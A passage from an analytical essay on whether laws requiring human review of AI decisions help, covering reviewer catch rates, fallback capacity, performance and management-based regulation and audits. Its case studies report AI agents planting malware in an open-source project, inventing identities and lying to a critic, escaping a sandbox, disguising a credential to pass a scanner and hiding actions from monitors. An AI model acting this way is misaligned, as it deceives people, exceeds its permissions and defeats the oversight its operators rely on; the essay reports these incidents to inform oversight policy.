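The weakest assumption in this calculation is that reviewers catch severe errors as often as ordinary ones. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1,000 wrong. Of these errors, 990 each do one unit of harm, the same as a false override, and the other ten each do 1,000 units. A reviewer who wrongly overrides 2% of the correct decisions causes 1,980 units of harm. If that reviewer catches 30% of both kinds of error, they prevent 3,297 units. If they catch 30% of the ordinary errors but only 5% of the severe ones, they prevent 797 units, and review does more harm than good. To break even while still catching 30% of the ordinary errors, they have to catch about 17% of the severe ones.

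Reviewers can find severe errors easier to catch, because a manager told to dismiss a whole department is more likely to stop and ask. But a severe error that nobody foresaw can be harder to catch, because reviewers weren't trained to look for it. The only measured rate of catching such errors in the evidence so far comes from Anthropic's experiment, where testers refused 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands.

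A defender of review can always make the formula favour it by imagining a large enough L. A clean record can't rule out such a loss, since a system that has made 10,000 decisions without a disaster may still cause one in about every 3,000 decisions. But the same argument would justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster, however little the precaution helps. How often reviewers catch severe failures therefore matters at least as much as how large those failures are.

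### Whether people and systems fail in the same cases

A reviewer can catch an error only by being right where the system is wrong. Suppose a system is wrong in 10 of 1,000 cases and a person working alone is wrong in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, the person will be right in about nine of the ten cases the system gets wrong. If the same things mislead both, the person may be wrong in all ten and catch none of the errors, even though the person's overall accuracy is unchanged.

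Reviewers lose some of this independence when they check an AI's work with another AI built on the same underlying model. In Bauer's model, the chance of establishing that an AI product has failed is

θ × (1 − ξ × κ)

where θ is the chance if the checker's tools have nothing in common with the system, ξ measures how heavily the checker relies on the same model, and κ is the share of AI errors that the two have in common. If θ is 80%, the checker relies entirely on the same model and half of the errors are common to both, the chance falls to 40%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a company could employ a reviewer, buy them a good AI assistant and halve their usefulness.

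People may be most useful when conditions change. A lender's software might keep approving loans in a town after the closure of its main factory is announced, while a loan officer who lives there knows that many applicants are about to lose their jobs. Gaube and colleagues list such declines in performance over time, known as model drift, among the risks that oversight should address.

If the error rate in the first example rose from 1% to 10%, the same reviewer, with no improvement in skill, would correct 30 outputs in 1,000 and spoil 18. Review would then raise accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 1.68.

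A person who sees one file at a time may not realise that errors have become ten times more common. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which somebody studies results across many cases and can have the system retrained or redesigned. Drift is usually easier to see in the combined results, but a rule that requires a person to approve each decision does not ensure that anyone studies them.

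### The value of being able to switch back

People who can still do the work can also take over if an organisation's system fails. Gaube and colleagues call this handover, and treat it as a less demanding goal than spotting the system's errors.

In economic terms, the organisation is buying an option. It pays a little every year for the ability to change course later. If keeping that ability costs k a year, the chance of a serious failure in a year is q, and the ability reduces the loss from such a failure from H to h, it is worth keeping if

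k < q × (H − h)

Suppose a benefits agency spends €300,000 a year on staff who could take over from its software. A serious failure would cost €10 million without them and €2 million with them. The staff are worth the money if the chance of such a failure is above 3.75% a year.

The option to return to human decisions is most valuable where automation would otherwise be hard to reverse. An agency that has kept its old procedures and some experienced caseworkers might switch back in days, but one that has dismissed all its caseworkers would first have to recruit and train replacements while claimants went unpaid. The value of this option does not depend on anyone approving the software's decisions while it is working normally.

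### Petrov's false alarm

Defenders of human judgment often cite Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, a satellite system for detecting American missile launches. Oko reported one launch and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. According to RFE/RL, a satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and the program meant to filter out such readings had failed.

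Petrov drew on knowledge that the system didn't have. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said, as quoted in PBH Network's *Meet The Man Who Singlehandedly Prevented Nuclear Armageddon*. He also distrusted Oko because its makers had rushed it into service.

There was a statistical reason for doubt too. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000, and the system raises a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Even if it detects every real attack, only about 1% of its alarms are genuine.

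Petrov's job was to evaluate the data and report to his superiors, and an automatic alert had already gone to the general staff, according to press accounts quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). He contributed expert monitoring, while other people had the power to retaliate or wait.

It is also uncertain whether he prevented a war. According to Physics Today, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have answered an American attack with a devastating one of its own. But Soviet leaders would first have had to believe the attack was real. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that nuclear retaliation requires confirmation from several sources. If the Soviet Union followed that rule in 1983, somebody else might have recognised the false alarm before anyone launched a missile.

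Petrov had little personal incentive to doubt the machine. In an account held by the National Security Archive, he was certain that "nobody would have said a word against it" if he had reported a strike. RFE/RL reports that his superiors at first praised him, but later reprimanded him over paperwork and reassigned him. A law can require a human reviewer, but the reviewer may still find it safer to agree with the system.

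### The code that an open-source maintainer rejected

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times. It gave the AI agents internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to prevent cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Agents using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

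In the most serious run, an agent submitted code with hidden malware to myNetwork, a real open-source program unrelated to the exercise. The code could enter the program only if the developer who maintained it accepted the change. The agent invented identities to pressure the developer to accept it.

The maintainer refused, but Sinan Can Demir had already noticed the problem. Reuters (2026) identified him as a computer science student in Texas who had come across the project while looking for work to put on his CV. When he posted a warning, the agent denied it and used a second false account to support the denial, and Demir began to doubt his own judgment. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that he then ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right.

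Case-by-case approval helped here because the code had to wait for a person's decision, which gave Demir time to object. But nobody had assigned him to review anything, and a law that made the maintainer responsible would not have brought him into the review. His use of Claude also shows how easily a reviewer can lose independence, since the same company makes Claude and Mythos 5. Running the code was a better check because it gave him evidence that didn't depend on a model's assessment.

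Some of the agents' code ran where no person had to approve it. Gooding, writing for the software security company Socket, reports in *UK Cyber Test* that code from another AISI run executed in at least 53 of GitHub's automated, isolated environments, though AISI found no sign that it got out of them. During a separate Anthropic test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to a public software library, and the package ran on 15 real systems before the library removed it. The cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but they support the claim that requiring approval can stop code that would otherwise run automatically.

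Human approval is less reliable against an agent that can try again elsewhere. If each maintainer independently caught 90% of attempts to add malware, an agent that targeted 10 projects would have about a 65% chance of getting it into at least one. With 50 projects, the chance would be over 99%.

On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff ended the agents' activity by shutting down every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had started on 25 July, and AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the exercise could have caught it sooner. AISI also writes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

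In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compared this incident with similar ones at AI companies. "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored," he said.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI let some of its employees use a model designed to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

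In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results from a public benchmark only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

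OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own. A person asked to approve the steps one at a time might have allowed all of them. This is a serious problem for laws that require approval of an agent's individual actions, because even a careful reviewer may never see the decision that matters.

OpenAI found the problems by monitoring limited use, and it could withdraw access while it fixed them. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built an automated monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. A person still makes some decisions, but only when the monitor raises an alarm.

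Before restoring limited access, OpenAI recreated some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It did not publish a catch rate or a false-alarm rate, and it judged the severity itself.

The pause didn't reverse everything. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the model's idea, a useful technique for training AI models, and used it in their own entries. OpenAI could not have recalled a leaked password or medical record either, though it could have changed the password.

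The power to stop a system is also useless until somebody notices the failure. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that it expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over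 security concerns* quotes OpenAI's claim that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that two outside AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a different weakness, an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

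In both of OpenAI's responses, managers suspended a whole system, and nobody needed to approve its individual outputs. Defenders can fairly call this a human ability to change course, but it differs from the ability that SB 947 or a two-person identity check creates. The suspensions also depended on the company's willingness to accept the losses from stopping, which may be weaker when a competitor is close behind.

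### What selected successes can prove

People tell Petrov's story because he was right and the stakes were enormous. A maintainer who accepts well-hidden malware may never find out, so that failure leaves no comparable story. If 1,000 reviewers each had a 1% chance of catching a disaster, about ten would succeed, and a reader who heard only about those ten would greatly overestimate how well human review works.

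These cases do show that people sometimes catch failures a system's designers did not foresee. To estimate how often, researchers would also have to count the failures people missed. They can do this by planting failures, as Anthropic did in its experiment. Organisations could also keep records of near misses, including those people discovered only by luck.

### Keeping the capacity alive

The insurance argument depends on somebody still being able to do the work when the system fails. *The oversight paradox*, from the World Economic Forum, argues that the loss of skill described earlier gets worse as AI improves. The colonoscopy studies gave mixed evidence of skill loss, but the doctors in them still did some examinations without AI. There is more reason to worry about a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts without writing one.

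Companies may also have little reason to pay for this competence because, as Bauer points out, it is invisible in the product. Two firms can sell identical reports even though only one employs people who could take over if the AI failed, and the other firm is probably cheaper.

A firm could show its confidence by promising to pay if its product fails. But if a customer can prove only half of all failures, the firm must promise €2 million to cover a €1 million loss on average. Bauer's model suggests that customers can't use such promises to tell the two firms apart where courts enforce them only up to the customer's actual loss. The model is theoretical, but it gives defenders a reason for regulation, since customers may not pay for a fallback they can't see.

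One remedy is to have people regularly do some of the work without the system, as pilots have to fly without the autopilot. This can reduce accuracy far less than reviewing everything. Suppose people are wrong 10% of the time and the system 1%. If people handle 20 of every 1,000 cases alone, they add about 1.8 errors, while the reviewer in this section's first example adds almost 17. If the 20 cases are a random sample, people may also notice from the results that the system has started to do badly. But nobody knows how many cases are enough to preserve a skill, and this practice doesn't catch errors in the other 980.

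A fallback also needs enough staff. If a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and a person can make 50, replacing it completely would take 200 people. Few organisations would employ that many as a backup. They could instead decide in advance which cases can't wait. If 5% are urgent, ten people could handle those while the rest waited until the system was repaired.

Drills can test whether the organisation can stop the system. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and ceased all activity. It also recommends including agents that work together, because testing agents one at a time can miss what a group can do.

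An organisation can't rehearse a specific failure that nobody has imagined, but it can practise responses that are useful in many different failures, such as cutting off a system's access, warning the people affected and moving urgent work to trained staff. It may have to respond before anyone understands the cause. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, and OpenAI was still uncertain why it had written them.

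## Setting a safety standard instead of requiring a person

A law can require an automated system to produce safe results and let the company decide whether to use human reviewers. Another kind of law requires the company to find and manage the system's risks without specifying the method or the result. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied when each kind works. His research supports some of the critics' complaints about mandatory review, but he also describes how their preferred alternative can fail.

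### Three ways to write one rule

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, identify three stages of a firm's work at which regulation can intervene. A prescriptive rule, which they call technology-based, specifies how the firm must act. A performance-based standard applies to the results of the firm's actions. A management-based rule applies to planning. It requires the firm to identify hazards, choose its own safeguards, and monitor and correct them.

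A law on automated loan refusals could take any of these forms:

| Type of rule | What the law might require | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive | A trained employee reviews every refusal before it takes effect | Whether an employee signed each file |
| Performance-based | No more than 2% of refusals are wrong | A random sample of refusals |
| Management-based | The lender works out how its system could wrongly refuse people, chooses safeguards, measures whether they work and fixes those that don't | The plan, the measurements and what the lender did about them |

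The performance-based version would let a lender keep its reviewers or replace them with better software, while the management-based version would also let it keep them but require it to find out how many errors they catch.

Coglianese and Lazer expect prescriptive rules to work where firms and their technology are similar and stable enough for one method to suit them all. Performance-based standards work where the government can measure results cheaply. They think the case for management-based rules is strongest when neither condition holds. In American meat processing, for example, plants differ too much for one detailed procedure, and inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which rarely reveals microbes. Since the 1990s, regulators have required each plant to identify the points where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, and keep records.

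A duty to review every decision poorly meets the conditions for a prescriptive rule, because whether a reviewer helps depends on the system's error rate, which differs between companies and changes with each new version.

Some evidence suggests that management-based rules work. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to write safety plans. Firms in Massachusetts have to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but don't have to carry out their plans, and about 80% of the facilities in one survey still carried out at least part of them.

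That result may not carry over to AI, because a factory that uses fewer chemicals often saves money. A lender that discovers its reviewers miss most errors may only face a new expense. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm plans voluntarily if

expected payoff from carrying out the plan > cost of planning

and carries out the plan voluntarily only if the payoff turns out to be positive. If neither is true, the regulator has to penalise both a failure to plan and a failure to act on the plan. Penalising only inaction can backfire, because a firm that must fix whatever it finds has a reason not to look. A lender in that position might never measure its reviewers' catch rate.

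### What a performance standard needs

To enforce the 2% limit on wrong refusals, a regulator would need a way to measure whether a refusal was wrong, a reason for choosing 2%, a test, and monitoring after the lender has passed.

Wrongful refusals are hard to measure because nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid. An inspector could instead check whether the lender followed its own published criteria, but the criteria themselves may be at fault. Any limit on wrongful refusals also needs to be compared with the error rate of human loan officers. A 2% limit would require an improvement on officers who wrongly refuse 5% of applicants, but would allow worse results than those of officers who wrongly refuse 1%.

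The measured error rate also depends partly on chance. If an inspector examines 1,000 refusals and finds 20 wrong, the lender's true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 3.1%. And a lender that passes this year may fail next year if economic conditions change.

A legislator could avoid setting a number by requiring refusals to be "reasonably accurate". In *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead compare two rules for plants growing beside a railway. One prohibits them from becoming a fire hazard or obstructing visibility, and the other requires them to be kept at least three feet from the track. The looser rule suits more situations but gives both the railway and the inspector more room to argue.

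Their article, which summarises a workshop of regulators and researchers, also complicates the critics' argument about cost. Performance standards can be expensive for small firms, which must work out for themselves how to comply, and some would rather be told what to do. A small lender might find it cheaper to pay an employee to read each refusal than to prove statistically that its software meets a limit. Official guidance can reduce this cost, but firms may come to treat it as a prescriptive rule.

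Several participants thought performance standards were better in most situations, but the organisers searched for systematic studies comparing them with other kinds of regulation and found none. Some participants also called prescriptive rules a "fig leaf" that can hide uncertainty about safety. That criticism applies well to mandatory review, because a legislator can require a reviewer without saying how many wrong decisions are acceptable or whether the reviewer will keep errors below that number.

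### How many miles would prove a car safe

Rare disasters are the hardest case for a performance standard. The RAND report *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

If every mile carries the same small chance F of a death, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. To show with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the cars need a deathless run of

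n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

miles. With C at 95% and F at 1.09 in 100 million, n is about 275 million. A quick approximation for 95% confidence is 3 divided by F. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. By the same method, one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

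*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind from RAND and two companies rely on the normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which Kalra and Paddock calculated without that distribution. It also matters little for the 8.8 billion figure, because a fleet driving that far at the human rate would have about 96 deaths, enough for the approximation to work. But it is a good reason to use exact methods for a fleet with only a few deaths.

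Waymo had driven 271 million driverless miles by June 2026, almost the minimum. The comparison is loose because the formula assumes a constant risk, while Waymo has changed its software many times and drives mostly in cities. Waymo could accumulate those miles only because regulators let its cars carry passengers before it had driven them. A law that required statistical proof about deaths before allowing any driverless cars on the road would in practice have banned them.

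Regulators can get evidence sooner by counting injuries, which are more common than deaths. Human drivers cause about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show a lower rate. California's 500,000-mile stages for driverless trucks are too short to show this. A truck that finished a stage without injuring anyone could still have an injury rate of up to about 600 per 100 million miles. A good record on minor injuries also doesn't guarantee a low death rate.

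A developer can test an AI agent much faster than a car can cover miles. To show that an agent causes a disaster less than once in 100,000 tasks, the developer would need to run about 300,000 tasks without a disaster. These could be simulated, but the result would apply to real work only if the simulated tasks resembled it.

A legislator who requires a human operator is also relying on a prediction, because nobody has driven enough miles to show how many deaths operators prevent.

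### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Great Britain has chosen a performance-based approach to self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle that can travel autonomously, safely and legally. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

This standard is higher than beating the average driver, but harder to measure. Crash records cover all drivers, and nobody keeps a separate count for the careful and competent ones, so an official will have to judge whether a vehicle qualifies, as the inspector does when deciding whether a bush obstructs visibility.

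On 17 June 2026, the government published draft safety principles for comment in *Automated vehicles* (2026). Its announcement, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, groups the expected behaviour under vehicle control, responding to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions, and describes the benchmark as consistent with United Nations vehicle regulations. Examiners can test such behaviour without waiting for deaths. A behavioural standard also covers failures that crash rates miss, such as driving past a school bus or blocking a fire engine.

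Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on safety* explains that the Act provides for monitoring once vehicles are in use, as well as testing before approval, with criminal penalties for companies that fail to disclose safety data. These duties matter because a company knows much more about its vehicles than the regulator does.

There is no record yet of how well this works. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* describes ten draft principles, with consultation ending on 9 September 2026 and full implementation expected in the second half of 2027. Rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026*. A 2018 law let ministers list vehicles as automated, but Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) reported in June that ministers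 had listed none.

### Passing the test without being safe

Volkswagen evaded American pollution limits for seven years. Its diesel cars met the limits in the laboratory because their software detected the testing equipment, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much as the limits had led people to assume. In The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese points out that regulators discovered this only because a small non-profit group had paid a university researcher to test two cars on the road.

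Truck engine makers had faced a similar accusation in the 1990s. Their engines passed a laboratory test, but on the road the onboard computers allegedly adjusted the fuel mix to favour responsiveness over clean exhaust. The companies disputed this and settled for $83 million in 1998, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. Volkswagen later faced a $14.7 billion judgment.

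A performance standard can also fail by leaving too much unspecified or measuring too little. In New Zealand, performance-based building rules contributed to a crisis involving up to nearly 90,000 leaky and mouldy buildings. The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* describes American medicine bottles that met a standard for keeping children out but were so hard for adults to open that many left them open, making it easier for children to poison themselves. The first airbag standard used dummies the size of an average man, and airbags that met it killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor crashes.

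A standard for human review could repeat the mistake with the bottles. If a regulator measured only the catch rate, a lender could pass by telling reviewers to reject almost everything. The regulator would also have to limit the false override rate, just as the American braking standard tests for unnecessary braking.

AI developers could pass a flawed test without intending to cheat. If the test questions are in a model's training data, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Even if nobody programmed it to, a model that can tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Regulators can keep the questions secret and check how models behave in real use. OpenAI, for example, monitored limited use and found failures that its tests before deployment had missed.

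Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform performance tests can work for general-purpose AI, because people use it for too many different things. They accept these tests for narrow tools, such as an AI-assisted brake. For the rest, they prefer a management-based "leash". Under it, a developer would have to document what its system is for and how it could fail, attack the system to look for weaknesses, report incidents and perhaps accept outside audits.

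Coglianese and Crum say that their approach depends on human oversight, but they mainly mean managers and engineers watching over a product throughout its life. A company could provide that oversight without having anyone approve individual decisions. The approach's weakness is that "good management" is hard to define, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged in 2003, and a company may produce an excellent plan that has little effect on its software. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer might have recommended more night-time testing before the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, but the recommendation would have helped only if Uber had followed it.

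### Evidence and public approval before adoption

Under Green's proposal for government algorithms, which he calls institutional oversight, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency could not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or can't be trusted, even with a human reviewer. It would also need evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would then publish the justification, and could not start using the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

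A safety standard addresses Green's complaint that human review makes faulty systems look acceptable. Wisconsin's courts, for example, could not have used COMPAS scores before anyone had validated them on the state's population. The standard would also prevent many of the accuracy losses that reviewers cause, if the agency's evidence came from conditions like those of the real job.

The proposal does less for the individual. Officials would have to answer for adopting the system, but someone given a wrong score would still need a way to challenge it. Preparing the evidence is also a fixed cost, which a large state can afford more easily than a small town. Public approval makes sense for a court or a benefits agency, but it is hard to imagine voters approving every private lender's software.

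An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, recommended requiring a randomised trial before a high-risk system went on the market. The trial would have to show whether people could use the system's good advice and reject its bad advice. If the system was biased and reviewers couldn't prevent the harm, nobody would be allowed to use it in that form. In the author's own experiment, people hadn't learned to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

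Such a trial would answer the argument from error better than any general study, because it would test the reviewers with the system they would oversee. But it would have to be large. If review cuts the error rate from 5% to 4%, a trial needs about 6,700 decisions with review and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For a cut from 1% to 0.8%, it needs about 35,000 of each. A hospital introducing a very accurate system might never see enough cases.

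Planting errors allows a trial to be much smaller. With 200 planted errors, a researcher can estimate a catch rate of 50% to within about seven percentage points, measure the false override rate on correct outputs, and put both into the break-even formula. But reviewers who see many errors in a trial may be more alert than they would be at work, where errors are rare. A new version of the software could also make the result outdated.

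A legislator could use the same evidence to exempt companies from a mandate. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead describe "equivalency clauses", which let a firm ignore a prescriptive rule if it shows that it performs as well by other means. A law could require human review by default and lift the requirement once a lender showed that its software made no more errors without a reviewer. This would solve the problem of a mandate becoming harmful as the system improves. However, large lenders could afford the proof more easily, so small ones might be left paying for reviewers that their competitors no longer needed.

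### Sending only doubtful cases to a person

A company could also have people review only the cases in which the system's confidence is low. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues reached a related conclusion about chest X-rays. They would give most of them either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who hadn't seen the AI's prediction.

Suppose a system has high confidence in 900 of 1,000 cases and gets nine of them wrong. It has low confidence in the other 100 and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer catches half of the errors but makes 5% of the correct outputs wrong. The table compares this system with one that makes the same 29 errors but whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right.

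| Who reviews what | Errors if doubtful cases are riskier | Errors if confidence means nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 29 | 29 |
| A person reviews every case | 63 | 63 |
| A person reviews the 100 doubtful cases | 23 | 32 |

Selective review gives the best result when the system is less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and it costs a tenth as much as reviewing everything. Otherwise it is slightly worse than no review. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a regulator would need evidence for each system that it is less confident when it is wrong.

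A mistake the system made with high confidence would still reach the affected person unreviewed. Unforeseen failures may be of this kind, because a system's confidence won't necessarily fall when the world changes in a way it doesn't detect. Checking a small random sample of the high-confidence cases would help reveal such a change, and a right of appeal would let people contest individual errors. A company may also mislead the public if it advertises "human oversight" but sends only one case in ten to a person.

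Existing laws can make selective review difficult. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a significant decision made without a reviewer is solely automated, so a lender would need one of the article's exceptions. SB 947's duty to corroborate a score applies regardless of the system's confidence level.

### Independent audits

Auditors can check whether any of these arrangements works in practice. Illinois's audit law, which applies only to the largest developers, is management-based. The auditor examines whether the company followed its own safety plan, so a developer with a weak plan could pass.

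Illinois also sets few requirements for who may do the audits. The Malackowskis, whose company sells AI assurance, write in The Korea Times that an auditor must show competence and share no financial interest with the developer. But there is no licence, no register and no board to discipline a careless auditor. They compare the situation with the 1890s, when electrical products were causing fires and an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test them. That laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, tested the products themselves, and checking whether a company followed its plan is not a substitute for such testing.

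California passed a similar law in 2025, SB 53, but it requires no audit. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and gives government bodies powers to verify the developers' claims. They call the law a critical first step, but say that California needs better ways to evaluate AI systems and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

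At a company that makes millions of decisions, audits cost less than reviewing each one, though the fee is another fixed cost. Audits also make a company more answerable by requiring it to explain itself to an outsider, but they don't give a hearing to someone who has lost a job or a loan. A clean audit may give the public false reassurance, as a reviewer's signature does, especially if the auditor looks only at paperwork. If a lender relies on human review, an auditor could plant errors without warning to test the reviewers, then publish the results.
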